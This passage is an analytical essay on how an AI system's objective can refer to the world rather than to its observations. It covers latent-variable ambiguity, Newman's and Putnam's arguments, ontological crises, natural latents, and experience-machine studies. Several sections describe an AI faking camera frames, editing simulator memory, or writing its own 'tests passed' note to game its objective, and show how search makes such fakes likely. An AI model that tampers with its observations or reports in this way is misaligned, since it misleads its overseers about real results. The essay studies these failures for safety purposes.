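A designer might hope that a system with enough data would arrive at the right latent variables anyway. Data alone can't guarantee this, even with only two variables. Let $z_1$ be how far the apricot lies to the right of the plate's centre, and $z_2$ the brightness of the lamp, each scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose that they are independent, that both follow the Gaussian bell curve, and that together they determine the camera frame, $o = g(z_1, z_2)$. Now define two new variables:

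$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Each has an average of 0 and a variance of $(1+1)/2 = 1$, and their covariance is $(1-1)/2 = 0$. Because $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and Gaussian, $u$ and $v$ are jointly Gaussian, and zero covariance then makes them independent. So they are again two independent standard Gaussians. The frame is also a function of them:

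$$o = g\!\left(\frac{u+v}{\sqrt 2}, \frac{u-v}{\sqrt 2}\right).$$

A model with latent variables $u$ and $v$ therefore gives every frame exactly the same probability as a model with $z_1$ and $z_2$, so observing more frames cannot distinguish the two models. Changing from $z_1$ and $z_2$ to $u$ and $v$ rotates the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them. Any other rotation would also leave the probabilities unchanged.

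An objective can still go badly wrong if it uses the rotated variables. Suppose the designer wants the apricot centred and scores $-z_1^2$, which is highest at $z_1 = 0$. If the same score is applied to $u$ instead, an apricot two units to the right under a lamp two units dimmer than average gets the top score, because $u = (2-2)/\sqrt 2 = 0$. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one learned variable mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can also move the knife.

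Statisticians met this problem decades ago in factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden factors. According to *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023), the problem is solved if the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian and each measurement is a weighted sum of them. Those conditions are not enough when the mixture is nonlinear, and *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) notes that the underlying sources then generally cannot be identified from data. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes how to construct alternative latent variables that fit the data equally well, by converting each latent variable to a Gaussian, rotating, and converting back.

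The same ambiguity affects a current training method called LeJEPA. It trains an encoder, a network that turns inputs into lists of numbers, to give similar lists for related inputs such as neighbouring video frames, while keeping the overall distribution of those numbers Gaussian. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved that if the world consists of independent Gaussian variables that drift in a certain random way, the best possible encoder recovers all of them up to a rotation or reflection. They also proved that a planner can do just as well with the rotated variables, but only if its objective is unchanged by any rotation. Distance to a goal state that fixes every variable meets this condition, but "the apricot is centred, whatever the lamp does" does not, because it singles out one variable. Most things people want from a machine also depend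 on some variables and not others.

### What actions and extra assumptions add

Acting on the world can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the system varies the lamp's dimmer at random, which raises the variance of $z_2$ from 1 to 4 and doesn't affect the apricot. The original variables stay independent, but the covariance of $u$ and $v$ becomes $(1-4)/2 = -1.5$. A system that looks for variables that stay independent whatever it does can therefore reject $u$ and $v$. Simply turning the lamp up would not be enough, because that shifts the averages of $u$ and $v$ but leaves them independent, each with a variance of 1.

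Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) prove more generally, in *I Act Therefore I Am*, that a system can recover each of $d$ latent variables, up to relabelling and rescaling, if $2d+1$ actions change how the variables evolve in sufficiently different ways. For two variables, such as the apricot and the lamp, five such actions are enough. The theorem assumes that separate random disturbances affect the different variables, and that each observation reveals the complete latent state. The second assumption excludes some of the cases that matter most, such as a wax apricot that looks exactly like a real one.

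Zheng and colleagues use no actions and instead assume that each latent variable has a different "footprint", meaning the set of observed quantities it influences. Moving the apricot might change 100 pixels near the plate, while the lamp affects all 1,000 pixels in the frame, for a total of 1,100 links between latent variables and pixels. After the rotation, $u$ and $v$ each affect all 1,000 pixels, for a total of 2,000 links. Choosing the rotation with the fewest links therefore recovers the apricot and the lamp, provided that no effects cancel out exactly. If two latent variables had the same footprint, the method could not separate them.

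These theorems guarantee that some variable in the model tracks the apricot's position, but they don't identify which one. A designer still needs a way to find it, such as Hibbard's matching program.

### Newman's objection to Russell

Both methods pick out latent variables by their relations to one another and to the observations. By 1927, Bertrand Russell no longer treated tables as constructions out of sense data. He thought that people can know only the *structure* of the external world, meaning the pattern of such relations among things, and not what the things are like in themselves.

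The mathematician Max Newman objected that this is hardly any knowledge at all. His argument, in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), is that any collection of things can have any structure, provided there are enough of them. Suppose a model says that the first of three things stands in some relation to the second, and the second to the third. Take a spoon, the moon and the city of Lima. The pairs (spoon, moon) and (moon, Lima) form a relation with exactly that structure. In general, let $R$ be the relation in the model and let $f$ assign a different thing to each item in the model. Then

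$$R' = \{(f(x), f(y)) : R(x,y)\}$$

is a relation among those things with the same structure as $R$. So the claim that the world has some relation with this structure says only that it contains at least a certain number of things.

Russell could have replied that he meant real relations, such as causation, not made-up lists of pairs. Newman anticipated this reply and said it forced the defender to distinguish between "trivial" and "important" relations. According to *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited*, Russell shared the usual view that appealing to importance would be fatal.

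Later philosophers have been less willing to concede that structural claims are trivial. Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, replies that the charge ignores the role of observation. If the words for observations keep their ordinary meaning, a structural theory also makes predictions that can be false. This is correct, but it adds little about what lies behind the observations, since the rotated model makes the same predictions as the original. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, argues that structural claims are still informative and may be the most anyone can hope for.

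*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz, 2017) probably gives the best reply, based on a second reading of Russell. On this reading, people know the structure of particular relations, and the only thing they don't know is which objects those relations connect. Knowing a kitchen's causal structure is then far from trivial, because most kitchens have a different one. But this reply assumes it is already settled which relation is causation, and Hilary Putnam's argument puts that in doubt.

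### Putnam's model-theoretic argument

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, Putnam concluded that a theory can meet every empirical and theoretical requirement without fixing a unique reference for its words. His own version of the argument uses a theorem of logic, but a simple swap illustrates it. Suppose we reinterpret every word in the theory as though the apricot and the lamp had changed places. "The apricot" now refers to the lamp, and "is on the plate" now applies to the lamp whenever it used to apply to the apricot. Every sentence keeps its truth value, so no test of the theory's sentences can show which interpretation is right. It doesn't help to add that "apricot" refers to whatever causes people to say "apricot", because "causes" can be reinterpreted too.

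David Lewis gave the best-known answer in *Putnam's Paradox*. He thought the argument refuted only one theory of reference, on which words refer to whatever makes the speaker's whole theory true. In his view, some classes of things are more natural than others and therefore better candidates for reference. Apricots resemble one another in ancestry and chemistry, while a class containing a lamp and every apricot except one has no such unity. Van Fraassen, in his own *Putnam's Paradox*, calls this position anti-nominalism because it holds that the difference between natural and arbitrary classes exists in the world itself. Anyone who accepts that can dismiss the swap, although some vagueness remains about cases such as apricot-plum hybrids.

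Putnam's argument applies equally to the word "camera", so it also gives no reason to prefer describing goals in terms of cameras instead of apricots. A program that computes a score directly from pixel values is unaffected, but only because it doesn't need a word for anything. For an engineer, Lewis's answer and Schulte's naturalness condition both raise the question of what networks learn easily.

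### Carrying a goal into a new model

Even a well-chosen variable can disappear when a model improves. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis* (*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, 2011). His example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function depends on how the atoms there move. If the agent adopts a quantum model, that model may have no variables for atoms, which would leave the utility function with nothing to apply to. An observation-based objective would avoid the crisis, but de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the environment that designers want.

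He proposes a translation instead. Let $U$ be a row of numbers that gives the utility of each state in the old model. A map $\varphi$ takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the old states, and the new state's utility is the average over that distribution. In matrix form, the new utility function is $U\varphi$. A second map, written $\varphi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse, goes from the old model to the new one. The maps should let the old model do the new one's work:

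$$\varphi^{-1} T_0^x \varphi \approx T_1^x, \qquad A_0 \varphi \approx A_1.$$

Here $T^x$ lists the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state after action $x$, and $A$ lists the probabilities of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The first condition requires that translating a new state into old terms, predicting the result there and translating back give the same forecast as the new model. De Blanc requires the same in the other direction. He measures the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and reduces it with a program that adjusts both maps.

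In his test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It wants to be at the right end, so $U = (0, 0, 0, 1)$. Then it learns that the corridor has five positions. The best of ten runs of the program gave this matrix for $\varphi$, rounded to two decimal places:

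| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column gives the probabilities that a new position maps to each of the old ones. The ends map to the ends, and the new middle position maps about equally to the two old middle positions. Multiplying gives $U\varphi = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1)$, so the agent still goes to the right end. If it had valued the old positions at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

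The method can also be applied to the wish about the ghost. Suppose the old model has one state with a content ghost and another with an unhappy ghost. Neither state ever changes, and both produce the same observations. The new model has a single state and no ghost. Let $\varphi$ send this state to "content" with probability $p$ and to "unhappy" with probability $1-p$. The only part of the mismatch that depends on $p$ is $-\log p - \log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 1/2$. The ghost therefore counts as half content whatever the agent does, so the wish no longer affects the agent's choices. This outcome is sensible, but the grandson might have preferred to tend his grandmother's grave, and nothing in the structure of the two models indicates this. Demski's appeal to a person's own standards would at least give the agent a reason to ask him.

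De Blanc offers his method only as a first attempt. It assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and it takes too much computation for large models. Even on the corridor, his program found several solutions that no small adjustment could improve.

### Natural latents

A designer could avoid some of these crises by choosing terms that later models are bound to keep. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its latent variable will be a function of another agent's. They suppose that both agents predict two observable parts of the world, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and agree on every probability. Their latent variables may be completely different. A *natural latent* $z$ meets two conditions:

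$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid z) = P(x_1 \mid z)\,P(x_2 \mid z), \qquad z = f_1(x_1) = f_2(x_2).$$

The first, *mediation*, means that $z$ explains everything the two parts have in common. The second, *redundancy*, means that either part is enough to work out $z$. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any fair-sized chunk of the gas is enough to work out the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk provide no further information about a distant one.

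Suppose the first agent has a natural latent $z$, and the second has some other variable $w$ that satisfies mediation. Given $w$, the two parts are independent, so $f_1(x_1)$ and $f_2(x_2)$ are too. Both equal $z$, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary, so $w$ must fix $z$. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. The second agent could use $x_1$ or $x_2$ as its latent variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. The first agent's variable is therefore certain to be translatable only if it can be computed from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

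The result holds despite small errors. For example, suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and is flipped in two batches of 1,000. The two batches nearly always have the same majority result, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The bias therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit of uncertainty for a fair coin flip.

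The theorem is encouraging for the apricot example, because a chemist could tell fruit from wax by examining either half of the object. Any model that predicts the chemistry of both halves, and explains everything they have in common, must therefore contain the distinction between fruit and wax in some form. The theorem also covers rotated variables. If the apricot's position and the lamp's brightness together form a natural latent, then $u$ and $v$ together determine them both, and we would need only the formula for converting back.

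However, the assumptions exclude much of what people care about. If two models agree only about camera frames, and wax looks just like the real thing on camera, no frame determines whether the object is wax, so the distinction fails the redundancy condition. The missing friend's happiness also fails it if no trace of it reaches anyone. Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. Where one exists, the theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't provide it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. They think people do this all the time, because a small child can learn a new word from a few examples and so must already have identified most of the likely meanings.

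### What trained networks learn

The theorem concerns ideal reasoners with explicit latent variables, which trained networks may not have. In an artificial world that met the assumptions, Klindt and colleagues recovered 2,048 latent variables, up to rotation, with an $R^2$ above 0.999, where $R^2$ is the share of variance explained and 1 is perfect. For a simulated arm with two joints, $R^2$ reached 0.95 when they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian process, but never exceeded 0.5 overall when a trained controller produced the movements. A controller with a goal visits only some positions, so a system trained on purposeful behaviour may learn a worse model of the world than one trained on random movement.

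In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further on small sets of examples to predict the force on each planet. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should do this easily, but this one predicted the forces poorly. When they searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a different and meaningless law for each of five samples of solar systems. In three of these laws, the force didn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law when a model had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

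Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and the networks usually proposed legal moves. When they trained a network further to draw the board, it often drew the wrong one, but with exactly the same legal next moves as the real board. The network had apparently kept only as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move. This is a problem for model-based objectives, because if the objective concerns the rest of the board, the model may have no variable for it.

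*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure with the planets to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. With continuous coordinates and some noise in training, a transformer learned a coherent model, and which model it learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With the last 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the orbit, as in Kepler's astronomy, with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, and the force less accurately, at about 0.9. With only the last two positions, it encoded the force at about 0.999 and the shape of the orbit at about 0.9.

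This shows that the earlier failure was avoidable, but it leaves designers with a new difficulty. Ellipses and forces are both correct ways to describe an orbit, and the version that used ellipses made better long-range predictions. So networks with the same data and the same success at prediction can learn different latent variables, depending on a choice unrelated to the objective. The researchers also knew in advance which quantities to look for. And reading a quantity out of a network doesn't prove that the network uses it, which is why Vafa and colleagues instead tested how their networks extrapolated.

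Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed a more optimistic idea, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that large networks come to resemble one another because they are all approaching the same reality. However, measures of similarity can rise with a network's size for purely statistical reasons. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects for this, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that most of the growth in overall similarity then disappears. Agreement about which inputs are neighbours still grows, for example that apricots are closer to peaches than to lamps. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues argue that the correction itself can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best match among many layers, so they regard overall convergence as an open question.

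Some of the similarity doesn't come from the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models on a scale where 1 means identical representations up to rotation and scaling. Trained models score 0.612, and untrained models with random weights score 0.864, presumably because they share a design. Even if models did converge, it would still be unclear what their shared representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that without a better account of what determines a representation's content, the hypothesis may count spurious correlations as representation. For instance, networks that learn from people's captions might all converge on a variable for what people call an apricot rather than for apricots themselves.

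### Four answers

"The world" could mean at least four things for a system that knows it only through a learned model. It could be whatever causes the system's inputs, whatever would exist according to the best future model, the structure that different models share, or the world as the designers describe it.

De Blanc's agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature, and it then learns quantum physics. The same gas still causes its thermometer readings, so on the first answer the world hasn't changed. But that doesn't help the agent score a quantum state. The thermometer is also one of the causes of the readings, and the agent could heat that instead of the room. On the second answer, the agent won't hold on to bad physics. But nobody can check an objective today if the terms for it don't exist yet, and the best model may describe the gas without any variable for temperature.

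Using shared structure works best here. Temperature is almost a natural latent, so if the new theory makes the same predictions about two distant parts of the gas and explains what they have in common, it must determine the temperature. Using the designers' own terms also works, because physicists kept the word "temperature" when they adopted quantum mechanics. It would not have worked for an agent that had to conserve phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed escaped from burning things, and someone would have to decide what purpose that goal was meant to serve.

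Suppose a system has only ever operated in a simulator, where a program draws every camera frame of a kitchen and the system learns to put simulated apricots on a simulated plate. The causes of its inputs are entries in a computer's memory. On the first answer, its objective was about those entries all along, so a system that found a way to edit them directly would be achieving its objective rather than tampering. On the second answer, the objective depends on how good the simulator is. As long as nothing goes wrong, the best model of the inputs may be a model of a kitchen. After enough glitches, it will be a model of a computer, and the system's objective may change as a result.

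If "the world" means the structure that a simulator and a real kitchen share, the objective transfers when engineers connect the system to a camera in a real kitchen, which is the reason for training in a simulator. But by the same standard a simulated apricot is as good as a real one, so the system could later run its own simulation of a full plate and count that as success. This is a practical form of Newman's point that matching a structure can be too easy.

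Only the designers' description clearly excludes the simulated fruit, because by "apricot" they mean something people can eat. But a system that has never left the simulator has no latent variable for anything outside it, so at first the description matches only the simulated apricots in its model. The designers have to give the system evidence that there is a kitchen outside and tell it that they always meant the fruit there, because a better description alone wouldn't solve the problem.

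## Where the comparison with human perception fails

The engineers who run the kitchen simulator can read its code and then walk into a real kitchen. Nobody can compare their own experience with the world in this way, because looking again only gives them more experience. A person who perceives also differs from a built system in other ways, and these differences affect how much we can conclude about AI systems from arguments about sense data, hallucination and knowledge.

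### Experience and success

Theories of perception concern conscious experience and what it allows people to know. An objective determines which outcomes count as success, and a system can have one whether or not it is conscious. Sense-data theorists distinguished perceiving from wanting. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that a person can be aware of a sense datum only if it really exists, whereas a hungry person can want an apple when there isn't one. An objective is like a desire in this respect, since the apricot system's objective can be about an apricot on the plate before the system acts, while the plate is still empty.

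Disjunctivists also have to establish more than a designer does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they must at least show that true perceptions and hallucinations differ in some significant mental respect. A world-based objective requires only that the external world differ between the two cases.

### Signals that anyone can overwrite

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the early sense-data theorists generally agreed that people know the properties of their sense data with certainty, and a stronger version of the view holds that people can't be wrong about them. On this theory, a sense datum can't be fake. If a scientist stimulates someone's brain so that an orange patch appears to them, there really is an orange patch and the person is right about it.

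A camera frame doesn't have this certainty. It begins as electric charge on a sensor and becomes a compressed file, then an array of numbers in memory, then an entry in a log. A bad cable or an intruder can make any of these differ from the others. If the log shows an apricot and the array in memory doesn't, somebody has to decide which of them is the observation $o$. The idea that an objective should start from what is certain therefore gives no reason to choose camera frames.

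A better historical parallel is the nineteenth-century philosopher William Hamilton's view that the image on the retina is what is given in perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sense Data* points out that this image is a physical pattern of light, so it isn't private. The same is true of a camera frame. This helps a designer, because two auditors can replay a public record but could never compare private sense data. But people who can access the record can also change it, and so can the system if its arm reaches the camera cable.

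### The designer's view from outside

People thinking about someone else's perception, for example in a vision laboratory, naturally distinguish the object in front of the subject from the experience it causes. The experimenter can see the object but has to infer the experience. But an engineer testing a robot can look at the plate in front of it, read its camera frames, and count how often the two agree over a thousand runs.

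An engineer who can inspect the scene can naturally say that a system with a working camera is well informed and a system watching a recording isn't, even though their inputs are identical. This weakens one step in McDowell's argument about knowledge, the claim that a fact beyond the reach of a person's only means of finding out can't make the difference between knowing and not knowing. That claim is tempting when one imagines being the person. Wright's sceptical complaint also matters less, because the engineer doesn't need the system to prove that its camera works. The engineer's advantage lasts only while people can inspect the scene, which they can do for a plate of fruit but not for the effects of a medical treatment over the next twenty years.

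Inspecting a system to find its goal is harder than inspecting the plate. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure objectively how far a system is directed at a goal. One existing measure is based on how well an agent's behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it is optimising for something. If every path in a maze leads into a black hole, a mouse wandering at random looks exactly like one seeking the hole, and whether the measure counts it as goal-directed depends on how the researchers model the maze. Even when a mouse clearly heads for some cheese, its behaviour may not show whether it wants that piece, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. Researchers can look for goals in a network's internal activity instead, but they still have to distinguish one goal from a slightly more specific one.

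Their conclusion seems too strong for the choice between apricots and images of apricots. If a network keeps choosing the screen, engineers have a definite result, whatever model they use to describe it. But the problem of detail is real, because engineers can't test for every slightly different goal.

### When the input is text

Sense data were supposed to come before any judgment about objects. Camera frames are similar, since pixel values don't assert anything and so can't be false. But a language model's input is text, which often already contains judgments that can be false, such as "There is an apricot on the plate." Reading such a sentence is more like hearing a report than like seeing, so the sentence's reliability depends on the writer's honesty and knowledge as well as on the channel that delivers the text.

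Sometimes the text is itself the result the user wants, as when someone asks for a poem. If someone asks for a repaired program, however, the message "all tests passed" is only evidence that the repair worked. A user's message "thanks, that solved it" is also evidence of a solved problem, but a designer who trains on such messages makes the message itself the measure of success. The form of the text doesn't show which of these cases applies.

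A model that works in many steps also reads its own writing. If it writes "the tests passed" at step 3, that note may be in its input at step 9. Ring and Orseau needed a hypothetical box to let an agent write its own observations, but a language model does this in ordinary work, usually for a good reason such as keeping track of a long task. If its objective were for its input to contain a record of passing tests, it could meet that objective by writing the record itself.

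The designer therefore has to decide what counts as observation and what counts as part of the world. One workable rule is to count the model's own text as action, count messages from users and other programs as observation, and label all text with its origin. An objective that uses the whole history can then give little weight to a claim of success that the model wrote itself. The rule fails if the system condenses its history into a summary that drops the labels. It will then treat its own note as an outside report, like the system that deleted its record of putting up the screen. Users are hard to classify under any rule because they write the observations and are also part of the world the objective is supposed to be about.

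### Searching for illusions

The largest difference is that people mostly come upon illusions by accident, while an optimiser searches for whatever scores highest. A stick looks bent in water whether or not anyone wants a bent stick. Suppose instead that the apricot system scores camera frames, and that 1 in every 1,000 plans it could consider fakes the frame. Suppose also that the fakes score best, perhaps because a good photograph shows the fruit more clearly than the live camera does. If the system draws 5,000 plans independently and picks the one with the highest score, the chance that it finds at least one fake, and so chooses a fake, is

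$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 0.993.$$

Now suppose that another 99 plans in every 1,000 put a real apricot in view, and the rest leave the frame empty. Someone who picks a plan at random and sees an apricot in the frame can be 99% confident that the fruit is there. For the plan that the search picks, the probability is about 0.7%. The camera works equally well in both cases, but its reliability on random plans doesn't show how reliable it is on plans chosen for their score.

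The argument depends on fakes scoring higher than honest successes. If they only tied and the system chose at random among the top-scoring plans, it would pick a fake about 1% of the time. Treating the draws as independent is also a simplification. A planner that varies its past successes may stay close to honest plans, while one that keeps refining whatever scores well could reach a fake much sooner.

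A model-based objective gives no credit for fakes that the model detects. If 1 plan in 1,000 produces a fake and the model detects 99 of every 100 fakes, then 1 plan in 100,000 still earns credit for a fake. The longer the system searches, the more likely it is to find such a plan.

| Plans considered | Chance of finding a fake at 1 in 1,000 | Chance at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
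| 100 | 0.095 | 0.001 |
| 5,000 | 0.993 | 0.049 |
| 500,000 | almost 1 | 0.993 |

To keep the risk constant, the share of unrecognised fakes has to fall as fast as the number of plans rises.

Training is also a kind of search, even for a system that never plans. If the system finds a fake by chance in 1 of every 1,000 training episodes, it will earn reward for doing so about five times in 5,000 episodes.

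McDowell's point that a fallible ability, such as recognising zebras, can still give people knowledge is less reassuring for an optimiser. Relying on such an ability is reasonable when its failures are unrelated to what the person wants. But a system that searches over plans also chooses the conditions in which it will later look, and searching for a high score can lead it to conditions in which its recognition fails.

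### The experience machine

People do sometimes look for pleasant illusions, and *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes a perfect one as a thought experiment. Neuropsychologists can stimulate someone's brain so that the person thinks and feels they are writing a great novel or making a friend, while they are floating in a tank. The person chooses two years of experiences from a large library, comes out briefly to choose the next two, and never knows while inside that none of it is happening. Other people can plug in too, so the person needn't stay out to look after them. In Nozick's 1989 version, the choice is for the rest of the person's life.

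Nozick's experience machine is a closer comparison than hallucination because it is about value. Nozick asks whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside, and sets aside whether they can know that they aren't already in such a machine. The person also knows what the machine does before choosing whether to enter it, just as the apricot system knows what a screen would do when it considers putting one in front of its lens.

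Nozick thinks that people would refuse because they want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people didn't make. In 1989 he added the case of a man who never finds out that his friends laugh at his art, his partner is unfaithful and his children detest him. The man enjoys what he takes to be his success and his family's love, but according to Nozick, "he wants them to be so", and his pleasure depends on believing that they are.

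Nozick also mentions a *result machine*, which produces in the world any result its user would have produced. It would satisfy an objective such as having an apricot on the plate. But he suggests that people would still find something missing, because they want to live their own lives. If he is right, people also value who brought about the final state of the world and how, which a description of that state leaves out. An objective defined over the whole sequence of events could include this.

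### Theories of well-being

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides accounts of what is good for a person into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. Hedonism is a mental-state theory, which holds that nothing can be good or bad for people unless it affects their consciousness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, a mental-state theorist can agree that winning a Nobel Prize makes a life better, but only through effects such as the pleasure it causes.

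On a standard desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes better when what they want actually happens, even if they never learn of it. *Happiness, Psychology, and Degrees of Realism* gives the example of parents. A machine could give them the feeling of having healthy children, but they want their children to *be* healthy. A subjective version of the theory requires only that people believe they are getting what they want.

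Hedonism resembles an objective over observations, the subjective desire theory one over the system's later beliefs, and the standard desire theory one over the external world. Nozick's deceived man does well by the first two theories and badly by the third. The resemblance is only structural, because an objective that someone gives a machine need not be good for the machine.

The standard desire theory doesn't fully support Nozick's view. Some people would like to plug in, and the theory implies that the machine would be good for them. If a person's desires are only about their own experiences, the theory has the same implications for them as a mental-state theory. Nozick therefore says that connection with reality matters whether or not people desire it. This is relevant to designers who want a system to give people what they want, because people can want pleasant illusions. A system could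 also change people's desires to match whatever is already the case, for example by persuading a customer to prefer an empty plate.

### Who would plug in

Most philosophers say they would not enter Nozick's experience machine. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 77% of 1,642 philosophers answered or leaned toward no, and 13% yes. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's original case to first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of 79 preferred reality.

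But in Nozick's case, reality is also the life people already have, and they may prefer it for that reason alone. Psychologists call an irrational preference for leaving things as they are *status quo bias*. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, cites an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about 10% accepted a free chance to swap. In another study he cites, about 60% of electricity customers preferred the mix of price and reliability that the researchers described as their current one, whether it was expensive and reliable or cheap and less reliable. Only 6% of each group wanted what the other had.

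De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this explanation by reversing the question. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and to choose whether to unplug. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

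Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, notes that the reversal makes the machine the status quo, so status quo bias now favours it. Weijers had tried to avoid this with a story about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Weijers asked students which life would be best for Boris from now on. Rowland used the same story but stipulated that both lives would be equally long and happy.

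In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers asked American adults online whether they should accept a place in a machine that would be far more enjoyable than reality. A second group also read that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would be out of contact whether or not the participants accepted.

| Case | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original case (Weijers) | 79 | 84% |
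| Already in a machine, real life not described (de Brigard) | 24 | 54% |
| Already in a machine, really in prison (de Brigard) | 24 | 13% |
| Already in a machine, really rich in Monaco (de Brigard) | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, machine more enjoyable (Weijers) | 82 | 45% |
| Boris, both lives equally happy (Rowland) | 81 | 90% |
| Machine more enjoyable (Weijers) | 140 | 58% |
| Machine more enjoyable, family and friends in their own (Weijers) | 101 | 32% |

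Status quo bias probably explains part of the pattern. The share who favoured the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's case and the story about Boris, but Weijers attributes only 12 of them to neutralising the status quo, another 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing other distractions. The bias also can't explain why many more of de Brigard's students chose Monaco than prison, since leaving the machine meant giving up a familiar life in both cases. Rowland's explanation is that many people value both pleasure and reality but give pleasure more weight. This fits the figures well, although groups of 24 allow only rough comparisons.

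Rowland's own result is the clearest evidence that reality matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked them to explain their choices. Only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference, and most said that reality matters in itself. We would also expect indifferent participants to split about evenly between the two answers. A better objection is that participants didn't have to give up any happiness to choose reality. Anyone who thought that reality might matter even slightly had every reason to choose it, so the 90% figure doesn't show how much happiness people would give up for it.

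The share of people choosing reality fell from 58% to 32% when their family and friends had all left, and this can be explained in two ways. People may have valued only the enjoyment of company, which the machine could still provide. Or they may have valued their actual friends, whom they could no longer reach in reality or in the machine. In that case, their values were about the world all along, but about particular people in it rather than reality in general.

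In another experiment, Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. A pill is also less strange than a tank, which could explain some of the increase, so this is only weak evidence that people object to false perceptions more than to artificial happiness.

About a third of the students who refused Nozick's experience machine gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as the risk of a malfunction. Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports such mistakes in 46% of philosophers who chose reality, compared with 39% of other people.

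Some of these mistakes matter less for the question of what people's goals are about. One of Löhr's philosophers refused to enter the machine, saying "I cannot ignore my husband and son". This reply is irrelevant as evidence about the philosopher's own well-being, because Nozick's case excludes obligations to others. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer similarly suspect that people rate a real life above a life in the machine that feels the same because the real one does some good for others. But a person who stays out of the machine for the sake of a husband and son has a goal about two people in the world, whatever its effect on the person's own experience.

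Matthew Silverstein defends hedonism by arguing that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. Even if that is true, it doesn't make pleasure the object of those desires. A child may come to love a grandmother because her visits were pleasant, and later want her to be well even if they will never see each other again.
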